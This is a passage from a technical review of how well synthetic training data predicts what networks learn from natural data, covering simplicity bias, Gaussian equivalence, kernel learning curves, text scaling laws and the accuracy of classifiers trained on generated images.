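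Jürß and Liò did better by looking at whole datasets. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the numbers for unbiased answers to the same request, and averaged the differences. They then found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to this average. These terms identified the topic of the bias with a score of 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the unbiased answers came from the same model as the biased ones, and 0.46 when they came from other models.

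The trace was therefore detectable, but only by averaging over many answers and comparing them with clean ones. If a generator is meant to replace natural text, the clean text to compare against is natural text. A researcher who reads a few hundred generated pages and finds them convincing has checked very little of what a network might learn from them.

### Improving a model and predicting one

Synthetic data can be useful for training without being faithful enough to answer questions about natural data. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a network would gain from a filter that removes badly spelled pages. Rewritten pages contain almost no spelling mistakes, so the filter would have nothing to remove and an experiment on them would show no gain, however well networks learn from those pages.

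Schaffelder and Gatt provide a real case in which the same data were both useful and misleading. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the human answers in Dolly, Llama's own answers, or answers from four small models including Llama. The answers from the four models were useful because training on them made Llama better at predicting human answers it had not seen.

They then measured how predictable each fine-tuned model's answers were to the original Llama. The original's answers had an average perplexity of 1.30. Fine-tuning on human answers raised this to 2.68, so the model was writing quite differently. Fine-tuning on the four models' answers raised it only to 1.38, and fine-tuning on Llama's own answers lowered it to 1.26. The decoding settings probably explain some of the gap. Even so, a researcher who used the generated answers to forecast the effect of the human ones would have predicted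 almost no change in how the model writes, when the perplexity of its answers doubled.

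## Which statistics of the data a network responds to

No generator matches natural data in every respect, so a researcher using one has to know which differences affect the network. One way to find out is to make copies of a dataset that preserve some of its statistics and scramble the rest. If a network does equally well with the copy and the real data, it is not yet using anything the copy lacks.

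In small photographs, the low-order statistics are means and covariances. A mean is, for example, the average brightness of one pixel across all pictures of cats, and a covariance measures how the brightness of two pixels varies together. A sharp outline involves many pixels at once, so describing it takes higher-order statistics.

### Simple statistics first

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks classify their inputs by low-order statistics early in training and begin to use higher-order ones later. They called this the distributional simplicity bias. SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the usual training method, adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples.

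They first worked it out for a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total. If m is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes, the weights first turn towards

m

and then towards

Σ⁻¹m

Weights along m assign a point to the class whose mean is nearer. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which both classes vary a lot. Fourth-order statistics then turn the weights a little further, and the neuron ends up separating the classes perfectly. A neuron trained on Gaussian copies of the classes, which match only their means and covariances, stops at Σ⁻¹m.

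*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) had already reported that networks begin by learning an almost linear classifier. The neuron's rule stays linear throughout training, while the statistics it depends on become more complex.

Refinetti and colleagues then trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which fall into ten classes, and on three synthetic copies of the dataset. They started from the same weights each time and always tested the network on real photographs. For the crudest copy, they drew random images for each class from a Gaussian distribution with that class's mean and covariance. The other two came from image generators, an older type called a WGAN and a diffusion model. The network trained on Gaussian images kept up with the one trained on real photographs for about 50 steps. The network trained on the WGAN's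 images kept up for about 1,000 steps, and the one trained on the diffusion model's images for about 2,000.

A full run was 200 passes through the data, or roughly 78,000 steps, so 2,000 steps is early in training. But Refinetti and colleagues also say the runs on real and diffusion images agreed for almost all of training, so the later gap was probably small.

Refinetti and colleagues had to use generators for the copies more accurate than the Gaussian one, because no distribution has a chosen third-order structure and nothing beyond it. A distribution with no structure beyond pairs is Gaussian, and any other distribution has structure at arbitrarily high orders. The generators' third-order and fourth-order statistics were probably somewhat wrong, yet networks trained on their images kept pace with networks trained on the real images long after those trained on the Gaussian copy had fallen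 behind. They infer that only part of the higher-order structure matters at that stage, which makes it more plausible that a short list of statistics is enough.

Which synthetic images work better for training can depend on the network. A simple two-layer network was more accurate on real photographs after training on the Gaussian images than after training on the WGAN's more realistic ones. For LeNet, a small network with filters designed for images, training on the WGAN's images worked better.

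### Testing a trained network on copies

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks on real images and, throughout training, tested them on synthetic images that matched chosen statistics of the real ones but were otherwise as random as possible (maximum entropy). When the chosen statistics are the mean and covariance, the maximum-entropy distribution is Gaussian.

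On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the copies rose early in training and then fell, often to below the 10% that guessing would give. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on copies that matched each pixel separately than on copies that also matched covariances. The fall hardly appeared on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because digits made from means and covariances alone are still recognisable, whereas copies of the CIFAR-10 photographs look nothing like the aeroplanes or cats in the originals.

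Belrose and colleagues also edited real images so that the statistics of one class matched those of another, for example by giving images of aeroplanes the means and covariances of images of trucks. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, a ConvNeXt network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they matched.

Their explanation for the order starts from the average loss on a dataset, which they write as a sum:

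E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (1/2) Σ L_ij C_ij + (1/6) Σ L_ijk T_ijk + …

Here μ is the mean input, C holds the covariances and T holds the third-order statistics. The derivatives L_ij and L_ijk measure how the loss curves around μ. At the start of training the later terms are small, because both the fractions and the statistics shrink quickly from one term to the next. Training aligns the derivatives with the statistics, so the later terms grow, and Belrose and colleagues expect them to become important in order. This argument gives a reason to expect the bias but doesn't prove it.

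The same idea applies to text once words are encoded as numbers. Let x be 1 if the first word of a passage is "New" and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the second word is "York" and 0 otherwise. The product xy is 1 only when both words appear, so its average over many passages is the frequency of "New York" at the start of a passage. Belrose and colleagues proved that, in general, the frequencies of word sequences, called n-grams, are equivalent to the statistics of the numbers that encode the text.

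They then generated text from the frequencies of single tokens and of adjacent pairs, and tested the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on it. The models' loss on this text fell to a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. Early in training, the models predict text mostly from token and pair frequencies, so they do well on text generated from those alone. Later, they also rely on other patterns in natural text and do worse. The final fall seems to come from in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text in its input without any change to its weights. In the largest model, the loss on this text began to drop from one token to the next, as if the model were inferring the text's statistics as it read.

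In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied structure that involves more words at once. They built copies of TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, in which at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens interact. The three-token copy contains sentences such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". As they trained a small transformer on the real stories, its loss on the three-token copy stopped improving after about 10,000 steps. Its loss on the nine-token copy stopped improving after about 30,000, and its loss on the 33-token copy was still falling at 100,000. Their models were tiny, and they could not rule out remaining errors in how they sampled the copies.

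### Revisions from 2025 and 2026

The bias also holds for networks that generate images. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a diffusion model on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and measured how well it removed noise from real images and from Gaussian copies. The model did equally well on both for about 1,000 steps, then did better on the real images. They found the same pattern with photographs of celebrities' faces.

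They also calculated how many samples a simple version of the network needs. With d input variables, it can learn pairwise structure from a number of samples roughly proportional to d, while fourth-order structure takes at least about d³. For 32-by-32 greyscale images, which have 1,024 pixels, that would be about a thousand images for pairwise structure and a billion for fourth-order structure, ignoring constants. Real networks learn edges and shapes from far fewer than a billion images. Bardone and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed to learn fourth-order structure drops to about d if that structure is correlated with the pairwise structure, as may be the case in photographs.

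Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found something similar in experiments. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). In images whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as textures, the amplitudes determine the covariances, and the phases contain the higher-order structure, including edges. An image that combines the phases of a bird photo with the amplitudes of a snake photo looks like a noisy bird.

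Ricci and colleagues trained a network to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace, and tested it on images whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first the swap made no difference, so the network was relying on amplitudes. Later it also began to use phases.

They then gave both classes the same amplitudes, so that only the phases distinguished them. The network was slow to start learning when all the waves had equal strength. It learned much sooner when both classes had the amplitudes of natural cotton, although the amplitudes still contained no information about the class. Deeper networks behaved the same way on photographs from CIFAR-100 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. A synthetic copy of the data could therefore preserve everything that distinguishes two classes and still give the wrong learning speed, because it got some apparently irrelevant statistic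 wrong.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes edits that give every class the same means and covariances. The edits sometimes add new information about the class to higher-order statistics, and some networks learned to use it after many passes through the data.

A position paper, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), cites 2025 work by Chang and Bergen, which found that language models form a part early in training that predicts each token from the one before. But the paper warns that the apparent bias towards low-order patterns may be a bias towards frequent ones, since many of the frequent patterns in natural data may be low-order. Calculations by Bardone and colleagues suggest that frequency does not fully explain the order of learning, because in them the order follows from how hard each kind of structure is to find. If the warning is even partly right, though,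 the order seen on natural images might not hold for data with a different mix of patterns, such as program code.

### Outcomes that depend on missing structure

Networks with nearly the same accuracy can have learned quite different things. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to distinguish two kinds of artificial image, one varying more rapidly across the picture than the other. The images had sharp edges and therefore strong higher-order structure. The network classified more than 98% of them correctly, and about half of its neurons learned to respond only to a small patch of the image, much like the filters that engineers build into image networks.

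A network trained on Gaussian images with the same covariances as the originals was only slightly less accurate, but none of its neurons developed filters that detect local features. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have thought the Gaussian copy nearly perfect, but one who used it to study how such filters develop would have wrongly concluded that networks don't learn them.

In-context learning is a clearer case of failure, because the network can lack the ability entirely. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, and the network had to label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels in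 its weights. In some sequences, which they called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy its label from those examples.

They then tested the networks on characters they had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for each sequence, so a network could do better than 50% only by learning from the examples in the sequence. Networks did better on this test when more of the training sequences were bursty, and when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. In-context learning appeared only when the training data had both properties. It was stronger when a character could have several labels or when the examples of each character varied more. It sometimes faded as training went on.

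When all characters were equally common, networks learned either to use the examples in their input or to memorise labels, but not both. They learned both when some characters were much more common than others, with a frequency exponent of about 1, close to that of words in natural languages. Recurrent networks never learned in context from the same data, so the effect of these statistics depends on the type of network.

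Later work has mostly added detail. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists both burstiness and a long tail of rare classes as necessary. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that the ability appeared about four times sooner with repetition within a sequence and about twice as soon with repetition across sequences, but that too much repetition led networks to strategies that generalised badly. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) argues that, besides burstiness and rare items, the many exact phrases repeated in natural text are important for in-context learning that doesn't fade. It found that the rate of such repeats differs substantially between collections of web text and Wikipedia.

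A generator that matched only the word-pair frequencies of natural data would leave repetition to chance. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies the mechanism that lets a model continue a phrase it has seen earlier in the text. It uses sequences that follow natural pair frequencies and adjusts the amount and reliability of repetition separately.

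Other abilities depend on different features of the data, such as the share of easy examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses simplified transformers that learn by trial and error to follow a chain of links to its end, with a reward for the right answer. It shows that if enough of the training chains are easy, with only a few links left to follow, the model learns efficiently and also solves longer chains. Without easy examples, its behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training. A researcher who tested this method only on hard generated problems would conclude that it doesn't work.

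### Random typing and Zipf's law

Matching a well-known statistic of the data does not show which statistics matter to a network. Zipf's law, the roughly 1/rank decline of word frequencies, is probably the best-known statistic of language, yet random typing reproduces it. The psychologist George Miller pointed this out in 1957, and *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (Berman, 2025) gives a recent derivation.

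Suppose someone presses keys at random, hitting the space bar with probability q and each of 26 letters equally often. A particular word of k letters then turns up with probability

q(1 − q)^(k−1) / 26^k

Longer words are rarer, but there are more of them. The number of words with up to k letters is roughly 26^k, so a k-letter word has a rank r of about that size. Substituting r for 26^k gives a frequency that falls as 1/r^α, with

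α = 1 + ln(1/(1 − q)) / ln 26

With q = 0.2, the average word has five letters and α is about 1.07, close to the value for natural languages. But "the" is exactly as common as "xqj", and a network trained on this text could learn only how often the typist hits the space bar.

The match is also imperfect, since all words of the same length are equally common and the frequencies fall in steps. Shuffling the words of a natural corpus is a stricter example, because it preserves the exact frequency of every word and the typical growth of vocabulary but removes the grammar and the bursts in which rare words occur. The word-frequency slopes measured in generated text, described earlier, can therefore show that a generator is wrong, but a correct slope would be only weak evidence that it is right.

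### How much fidelity is enough

How closely synthetic data must match natural data depends on the network, how long it is trained and what the researcher wants to know. A Gaussian copy of the data is good enough to predict the first 50 training steps of an image classifier, but not to find out whether the network will recognise a cat by its outline.

Which statistics a network responds to also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares a network to a file compressor that minimizes the total bits needed to describe its rule and correct the rule's errors. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3. The better rule gives a smaller total only beyond 5,000 examples, because it takes 1,000 more bits to describe and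 saves 0.2 bits per example. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. In this example, a synthetic copy that contained only what the crude rule needs would look perfect in a pilot with 4,000 examples and fail with 50,000.

The fidelity premise therefore still looks circular, because finding out which statistics matter seems to require a network trained on the real data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers rarely make controlled changes to training data at realistic scale, because it costs too much.

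A researcher can find out which statistics matter once, on small networks, and reuse the result. A company can train a small network on both the natural data and the copy, note where the results differ, and use the copy only for questions where they agree. This would be most useful if the relevant statistics could then go into formulas that predict learning without a training run. Belrose and colleagues give some support for relying on small networks. Among the image networks they tested, size made very little difference to when each kind of statistic mattered, and Pythia models that started from different random weights behaved almost identically.

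Small networks are a much weaker guide to which statistics matter for abilities that appear late in training. In the Pythia tests, large and small models behaved alike early on, but late in training the loss on generated text rose again in the smaller models, which seem to forget simple statistics as they learn complicated ones. A small network may also never develop the ability, in which case studying it can't show what the ability depends on.

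Testing a series of increasingly accurate copies until the answer stops changing can also mislead a researcher. For text, the copies might match the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of sequences of three and four. In all of them, the probability of the next token depends on at most the last few tokens, by fixed rules that a network can store in its weights. Looking back for earlier repeats would not improve the network's predictions, so training would not favor in-context learning. The researcher would find no in-context learning at any level, even though networks trained on natural text do develop it.

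## Predicting learning from measured statistics

To calculate an experiment's result from statistics of the data, researchers need a reduced description, a short list of statistics sufficient to predict how a given kind of learner will perform. Nobody has one for large language models, but theorists have found some for simpler learners, and in 2026 they began to apply the idea to networks trained on text.

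The most complete example concerns kernel regression, a method older and simpler than today's neural networks. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) calculated its learning curves on image datasets using two measurements, the covariance matrix of the images and a list of numbers that describe how the labels depend on polynomials of the images.

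### Kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts the label of a new image by comparing it with every training image. A function called the kernel scores the similarity of two images, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the scores:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, gives two identical images a similarity of 1. The similarity falls with distance as e^(−distance²/2σ²), so it is about 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The method solves one set of linear equations to find weights a that bring its predictions close to the training labels. A small penalty, the ridge, discourages very large weights.

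Theorists study kernel regression partly as a model of neural networks. An extremely wide network behaves like kernel regression if its initial weights are scaled in a certain way. Such a network is called lazy because its internal features hardly change during training, whereas the networks people normally use learn their own features.

For a wide Gaussian kernel and a single input x, the kernel is close to

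1 + xx′/σ² + (xx′)²/(2σ⁴) + …

Kernel regression is therefore much like ordinary linear regression on 1, x, x² and so on, except that it gives higher-degree terms less weight. It learns simple functions from a few examples and needs many more for complicated ones.

### A formula for what is easy to learn

The pixels of a photograph vary together. The covariance matrix identifies combinations of pixels that are uncorrelated with one another, called principal directions, and gives the variance along each. Karkada and colleagues propose that kernel regression learns polynomials in these directions, and that the ease of learning each one depends on a number called its eigenvalue. For the polynomial x₁^a x₂^b, the eigenvalue is

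λ = c₍a+b₎ × v₁^a × v₂^b

Here v₁ and v₂ are the variances along the two directions, and c is a coefficient that depends on the kernel and on the polynomial's degree, a + b. Each additional direction adds a factor of the same kind. The polynomials also need small corrections, such as replacing x₁² with x₁² − v₁, so that they don't overlap with simpler ones. The corrected versions are called Hermite polynomials.

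Suppose the variances are 1 and 0.25, and the coefficients are 1/16 for degree one and 1/256 for degree two. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 4 has these coefficients, apart from a factor common to every degree. The eigenvalue of x₁ is 1/16 × 1 = 1/16, and that of x₂ is 1/16 × 0.25 = 1/64. The eigenvalues of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² are 1/256, 1/1,024 and 1/4,096.

Equations that several groups had already derived turn the eigenvalues into a learning curve. With n training examples and a ridge of δ, one first solves for a threshold κ:

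Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n

Each fraction in the sum is the share of a feature that the method has learned. As n grows, κ falls and the shares rise. When κ reaches 1/64 in the example, the method has learned 80% of x₁, 50% of x₂ and 20% of x₁². A feature that contributes wᵢ to the labels leaves an error of (κ/(λᵢ + κ))² × wᵢ², so a half-learned feature leaves a quarter of its original error. The test error is the sum of these errors multiplied by a factor for overfitting.

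### Tests on images

Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and small versions of ImageNet photographs. SVHN has over 600,000 pictures of house numbers from Google Street View. CIFAR-5m has more than five million images produced by a generator trained on CIFAR-10, so some of the paper's evidence comes from synthetic data. Some labels were two-way distinctions, such as vehicles against animals or even digits against odd ones, and others were artificial labels made from a single polynomial.

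The predicted curves followed the measured ones closely across several kernels. For polynomial labels on ImageNet, the formula predicted how many examples the method needed to bring its error below 0.5, whereas many theories predict only how this number grows. When Karkada and colleagues assumed the same variance in every direction, the predictions no longer matched, so the unequal variances of natural images matter a great deal.

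This description is smaller than the data but still large. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the covariance matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries. The description of the labels adds 30,000 coefficients, which Karkada and colleagues estimated from 80,000 labelled images containing about 246 million values.

By a standard count, fitting 30,000 polynomials to 80,000 images takes about 10^14 operations, roughly as many as running kernel regression once on all 80,000. The calculation saves computing because the same coefficients can be reused for other kernels and settings. Karkada and colleagues point out that fully working out how the labels depend on the images would be as hard as the original learning problem, but their estimate only has to be good enough to predict a learner that trains on no more examples than they measured.

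### Training times for small networks

The eigenvalues also predict the order in which some neural networks learn. Karkada and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers to reproduce one polynomial at a time, on Gaussian data and on CIFAR-5m. These networks learned their own features. The time each one took to bring its error down to 0.1 was proportional to

1/√λ

In the worked example, the times for x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² are therefore in the ratio 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

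Suppose a synthetic copy of the data has the right variance along the first direction, but its variance along the second is 0.0625, a quarter of the true value. The eigenvalue of x₂ then falls from 1/64 to 1/256, and its predicted training time doubles. The last column of the table gives the times for the copy on the same scale.

| Feature | Time on natural data | Time on the copy |
|---|---|---|
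| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 4 |
| x₁² | 4 | 4 |
| x₁x₂ | 8 | 16 |
| x₂² | 16 | 64 |

An error in one variance has a larger effect on features that use that direction more than once, and it can also change the order of learning. On the natural data, the network learns x₂ in half the time it takes to learn x₁², but on the copy it takes equally long to learn both. If the copy understated the variance any further, the network would learn x₁² first.

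The rule is an observed regularity that nobody has derived from the equations of training. It held when Karkada and colleagues changed the networks' width, depth, learning rate and batch size, although a shallower network took longer to learn everything by the same factor. The exponent did change with how much the networks altered their features. Lazy networks, which barely alter them, needed time proportional to 1/λ, which would make the ratios in the example 1, 4, 16, 64, 256. In networks at the opposite extreme, the exponent fell from 0.5 to about 0.4. The rule also gives only relative times, so finding the scale still requires training at least one network.

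### When the formula fails

The formula requires each degree's coefficient to be much smaller than the one before, which is true of wide kernels. As Karkada and colleagues narrowed a Gaussian kernel on artificial data, the formula's predictions became worse and then failed at a width of about 1.

For some kernels, the predictions also need data that vary in many directions. One is the Laplace kernel, whose similarity falls as e^(−distance/σ) and so has a sharp peak at zero distance. The effective dimension, (Σv)²/Σv², where v is the variance in each direction, measures this spread and equals the number of directions when all the variances are the same. It is about 1.5 in the worked example and about 9 for the CIFAR-5m images. Karkada and colleagues found that the Laplace kernel usually needs about 20. They reached 21 on SVHN and 40 on ImageNet by partly evening out the variances and scaling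 every image to the same overall magnitude, so several of their successful predictions are for altered photographs. On real labels, the Laplace predictions failed without the rescaling.

The data must also be "Gaussian enough", in the paper's phrase. Along its main directions, CIFAR-10 is fairly close to a bell curve, SVHN is less close, the handwritten digits of MNIST are further away, and a table of mushroom characteristics is nothing like one. The formula's fit worsened in the same order, and for the mushrooms it captured only a rough trend. Simpler datasets were therefore harder to predict, probably because a direction that mixes many varied pixels is closer to a bell curve.

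Karkada and colleagues give no precise test of whether a dataset is Gaussian enough for the formula to work, so a researcher with a new kind of data would have to run some real experiments to find out whether the formula can replace the remaining ones.

### Gaussian equivalence

The idea that a covariance matrix could be enough to predict learning is older than this formula. A neuron adds up many inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the inputs depend on one another only weakly and no small group of them dominates the sum, then by the central limit theorem the sum should follow a Gaussian distribution, whatever the distribution of the inputs. It would then have the same distribution for the real data as for Gaussian data with the same means and covariances. Theorists call this Gaussian equivalence.

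In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) proved Gaussian equivalence for data from single-layer generators, under certain conditions on the weights, and conjectured that it also holds for deep ones. They derived equations for the test error of a two-layer network with a few hidden neurons that sees each example once. The equations matched simulations with inputs from deep generators trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

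For a learner this simple, random numbers with the right covariances give the same test error as realistic images. But in this work, a second small network with random weights computed each image's label from the random numbers that the generator had turned into that image. People's categories, such as "cat", may depend on an image in ways that a random network would not produce.

In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of learners that train only their last layer, on top of fixed features. They measured the covariance of those features on the full MNIST dataset, took the remaining quantities from the real labels, and predicted how well the learner would tell even digits from odd ones. The predictions matched its actual performance for raw pixels and for three other sets of features. In other cases,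 real learning curves departed from the Gaussian prediction.

MNIST suited Loureiro and colleagues' theory but fitted Karkada and colleagues' later formula badly. The difference comes from where each theory assumes a Gaussian distribution. Loureiro and colleagues measure covariances after computing the features, each of which may already combine many pixels. Karkada and colleagues treat the pixels themselves as Gaussian, which is a stronger assumption but means they don't have to build the kernel's features.

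Gaussian copies fail completely when the classes differ only in higher-order statistics. Suppose each example is three coin flips, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each written as 1 or −1, and the label is their product. Within each class, every flip averages zero and every pair of flips is uncorrelated, so the Gaussian copies of the two classes are identical. A learner trained on the copies could do no better than guess, but a network trained on the real flips can learn the rule. The formula's description would keep the rule, because it uses a Gaussian only for the pooled inputs and includes the label's dependence on x₁x₂x₃ separately. This helps explain why the formula can predict whole learning curves on CIFAR images, while the class-by-class Gaussian copies of Refinetti and colleagues matched real photographs for only about 50 training steps.

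The central limit theorem argument also fails when a neuron responds mainly to a few inputs that depend strongly on one another. Ingrosso and Goldt found such neurons, which respond to small patches of an image. Gaussian equivalence is therefore least reliable for networks that learn useful features.

### Scaling laws from text

Text is a harder case, because language models learn features and their data are sequences. As the amount of training text P grows, a language model's loss falls towards a floor roughly as P^(−α). Companies use such scaling laws to plan their training runs. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives α from two properties of the text.

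One property is how fast the connection between two tokens fades with distance. For every pair of tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues compared how often the second appears n tokens after the first with how often this would happen by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern in these differences falls roughly as n^(−β). The other is how much additional context improves prediction. The lowest possible loss when predicting from the previous n tokens falls towards its floor roughly as n^(−γ).

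A model that sees P tokens of text can estimate the connections between tokens only up to a random error of about 1/√P. It can't make use of tokens n places back until n^(−β) is larger than this error, so the distance it can reach grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within reach, its remaining loss depends on how much it misses beyond that distance. Substituting the reach into n^(−γ) gives

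α = γ/(2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and in TinyStories, the children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that an earlier experiment used. They then trained small GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on different amounts of each dataset.

| | γ | β | Predicted α | Cut in excess loss from ten times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
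| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 28% |

The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within error, over most of the range of dataset sizes. The theory also predicts how the losses at different context lengths are related, and the curves nearly coincided after rescaling by γ and β. The uncertainty is still considerable, at ±0.025 in the exponent for WikiText, so ten times as much text might cut the excess loss by anywhere from 23% to 32%.

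The method, as Cagnetta and colleagues used it, replaces many training runs but still requires at least one good one. They counted token pairs to find β, but they estimated γ from the losses of trained language models because there are far too many possible contexts to count. They describe the theory as free of fitted parameters, which is true in the sense that they did not adjust γ or β to match the learning curves.

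It may be possible to measure γ with less computation. Cagnetta and colleagues included infini-gram in their comparison, a model that predicts the next token by looking up matching sequences in the corpus and needs no neural network training. Its results agreed with those of the trained networks on how loss falls with context. An earlier group estimated the exponent at 0.23 by compressing text, though they used different data, mostly news articles, and measured characters instead of tokens.

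The formula also assumes that the model quickly learns to use all the information available to it. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, so a reduced description that works for one kind of learner may not work for another. They also cite artificial languages in which convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, beat the limit that pair statistics imply. A new architecture might likewise beat the predicted exponent on natural text.

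### Word counts and internal representations

Statistics of text can also predict how a model represents words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Several groups had found that the points for the twelve months form a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to how often pairs of words appear near each other.

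They start from word embeddings, a simpler kind of model that learns only from pairs. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, such models approximately learn the main patterns in a table with the entries

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

A pair that appears together as often as chance would predict gets 0, and one that appears three times as often as chance would predict gets 1. For months, the entry depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are, so the entry for April and May is about the same as the entry for October and November. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place.

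The main patterns in any table of this kind are sine and cosine waves. The largest pair completes one cycle a year and places the months on a circle, while faster waves add ripples to it. If the association between months fades exponentially with the gap between them, the measured rate of fading alone determines the size of every wave. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

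Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, and the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words affected by the time of year, such as those for weather or holidays, which keep the months arranged in a circle. A generator that got some word pairs wrong could therefore still produce the right geometry, as long as its errors were not spread across all the seasonal words.

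*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the idea to categories and their members, such as animals and dogs. It compares the geometry predicted from word co-occurrence counts with the vectors that Google's Gemma model uses to score possible next tokens. The two agree much better than they do when the hierarchy is shuffled. The counts also reproduce a pattern that others had found in Gemma, in which the step from a category to one of its members is nearly perpendicular to the category itself.

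These results predict where a language model places words, and a trained model is needed only to check the prediction. But a model's performance also depends on what it does with those words.

### What the researcher saves

Every successful prediction for natural data in this section began with measurements of natural data. Where a reduced description of the data works, researchers can avoid the training run, but they still need natural data to measure. This is a minor obstacle for text, because AI companies already have the text and counting takes little compute. Counting token pairs at a thousand different distances in a trillion tokens takes about 10^15 additions, about 300 million times fewer operations than training GPT-3 took.

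Measuring the statistics on generated text would save almost nothing and would add the generator's errors. The two corpora of Cagnetta and colleagues show how large such errors could be. TinyStories was not meant to imitate Wikipedia, but a researcher who used it as a stand-in would predict that ten times as much text cuts the excess loss by 35%, whereas the prediction from Wikipedia is 28%.

These learners are much simpler than frontier language models. The kernel work used tiny images and binary labels, and each of its networks learned a single polynomial. The text experiments used small models with a useful context of a few tens of tokens, while commercial models can take in more than 100,000 tokens at once and train on trillions. If the WikiText exponent held at all lengths, extending the useful context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about four million times as much text. It probably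 doesn't hold, since the connections between tokens in WikiText already fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens.

The text theory also covers only models limited by the amount of data, with enough size and training time to learn all they can from it. AI companies are limited more by compute than by text, so they often need to know how loss changes with model size and compute, which the formula doesn't predict.

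It also predicts only the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues raise the possibility, which they have not tested broadly, that many deep architectures share the same exponent on the same data and differ in the constant in front of it. If so, a researcher comparing two such architectures would get the same α for both and would still have to train them to find the constants.

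## Testing methods on generated copies of a dataset

When no formula predicts which of two methods will work better, a researcher has to train networks with both. The training data could be synthetic if the conclusions also hold for natural data.

Such a conclusion can concern a score, a ranking or a behaviour. Scores carry over if a network reaches the same accuracy, say 70%, whether it trains on the copy or the original. Rankings carry over if the better method on the copy is also the better one on the original. Behaviours carry over if a general pattern, such as one type of network learning faster than another, appears with both. If every method scores ten points lower with the copy, the rankings carry over but the scores do not.

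### Scores on generated photographs

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced each of the roughly 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet, which cover 1,000 categories, with a generated picture of the same category. They then trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the generated pictures and tested it on real photographs. It classified 42.65% correctly when trained on pictures from BigGAN-deep, then one of the best image generators, and 54.83% when trained on pictures from another generator, VQ-VAE-2. When trained on the real photographs, it classified 73.09% correctly.

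The drop in accuracy varied widely between categories. The network trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised no hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. In six categories, including red foxes and strawberries, it did slightly better than the network trained on real photographs.

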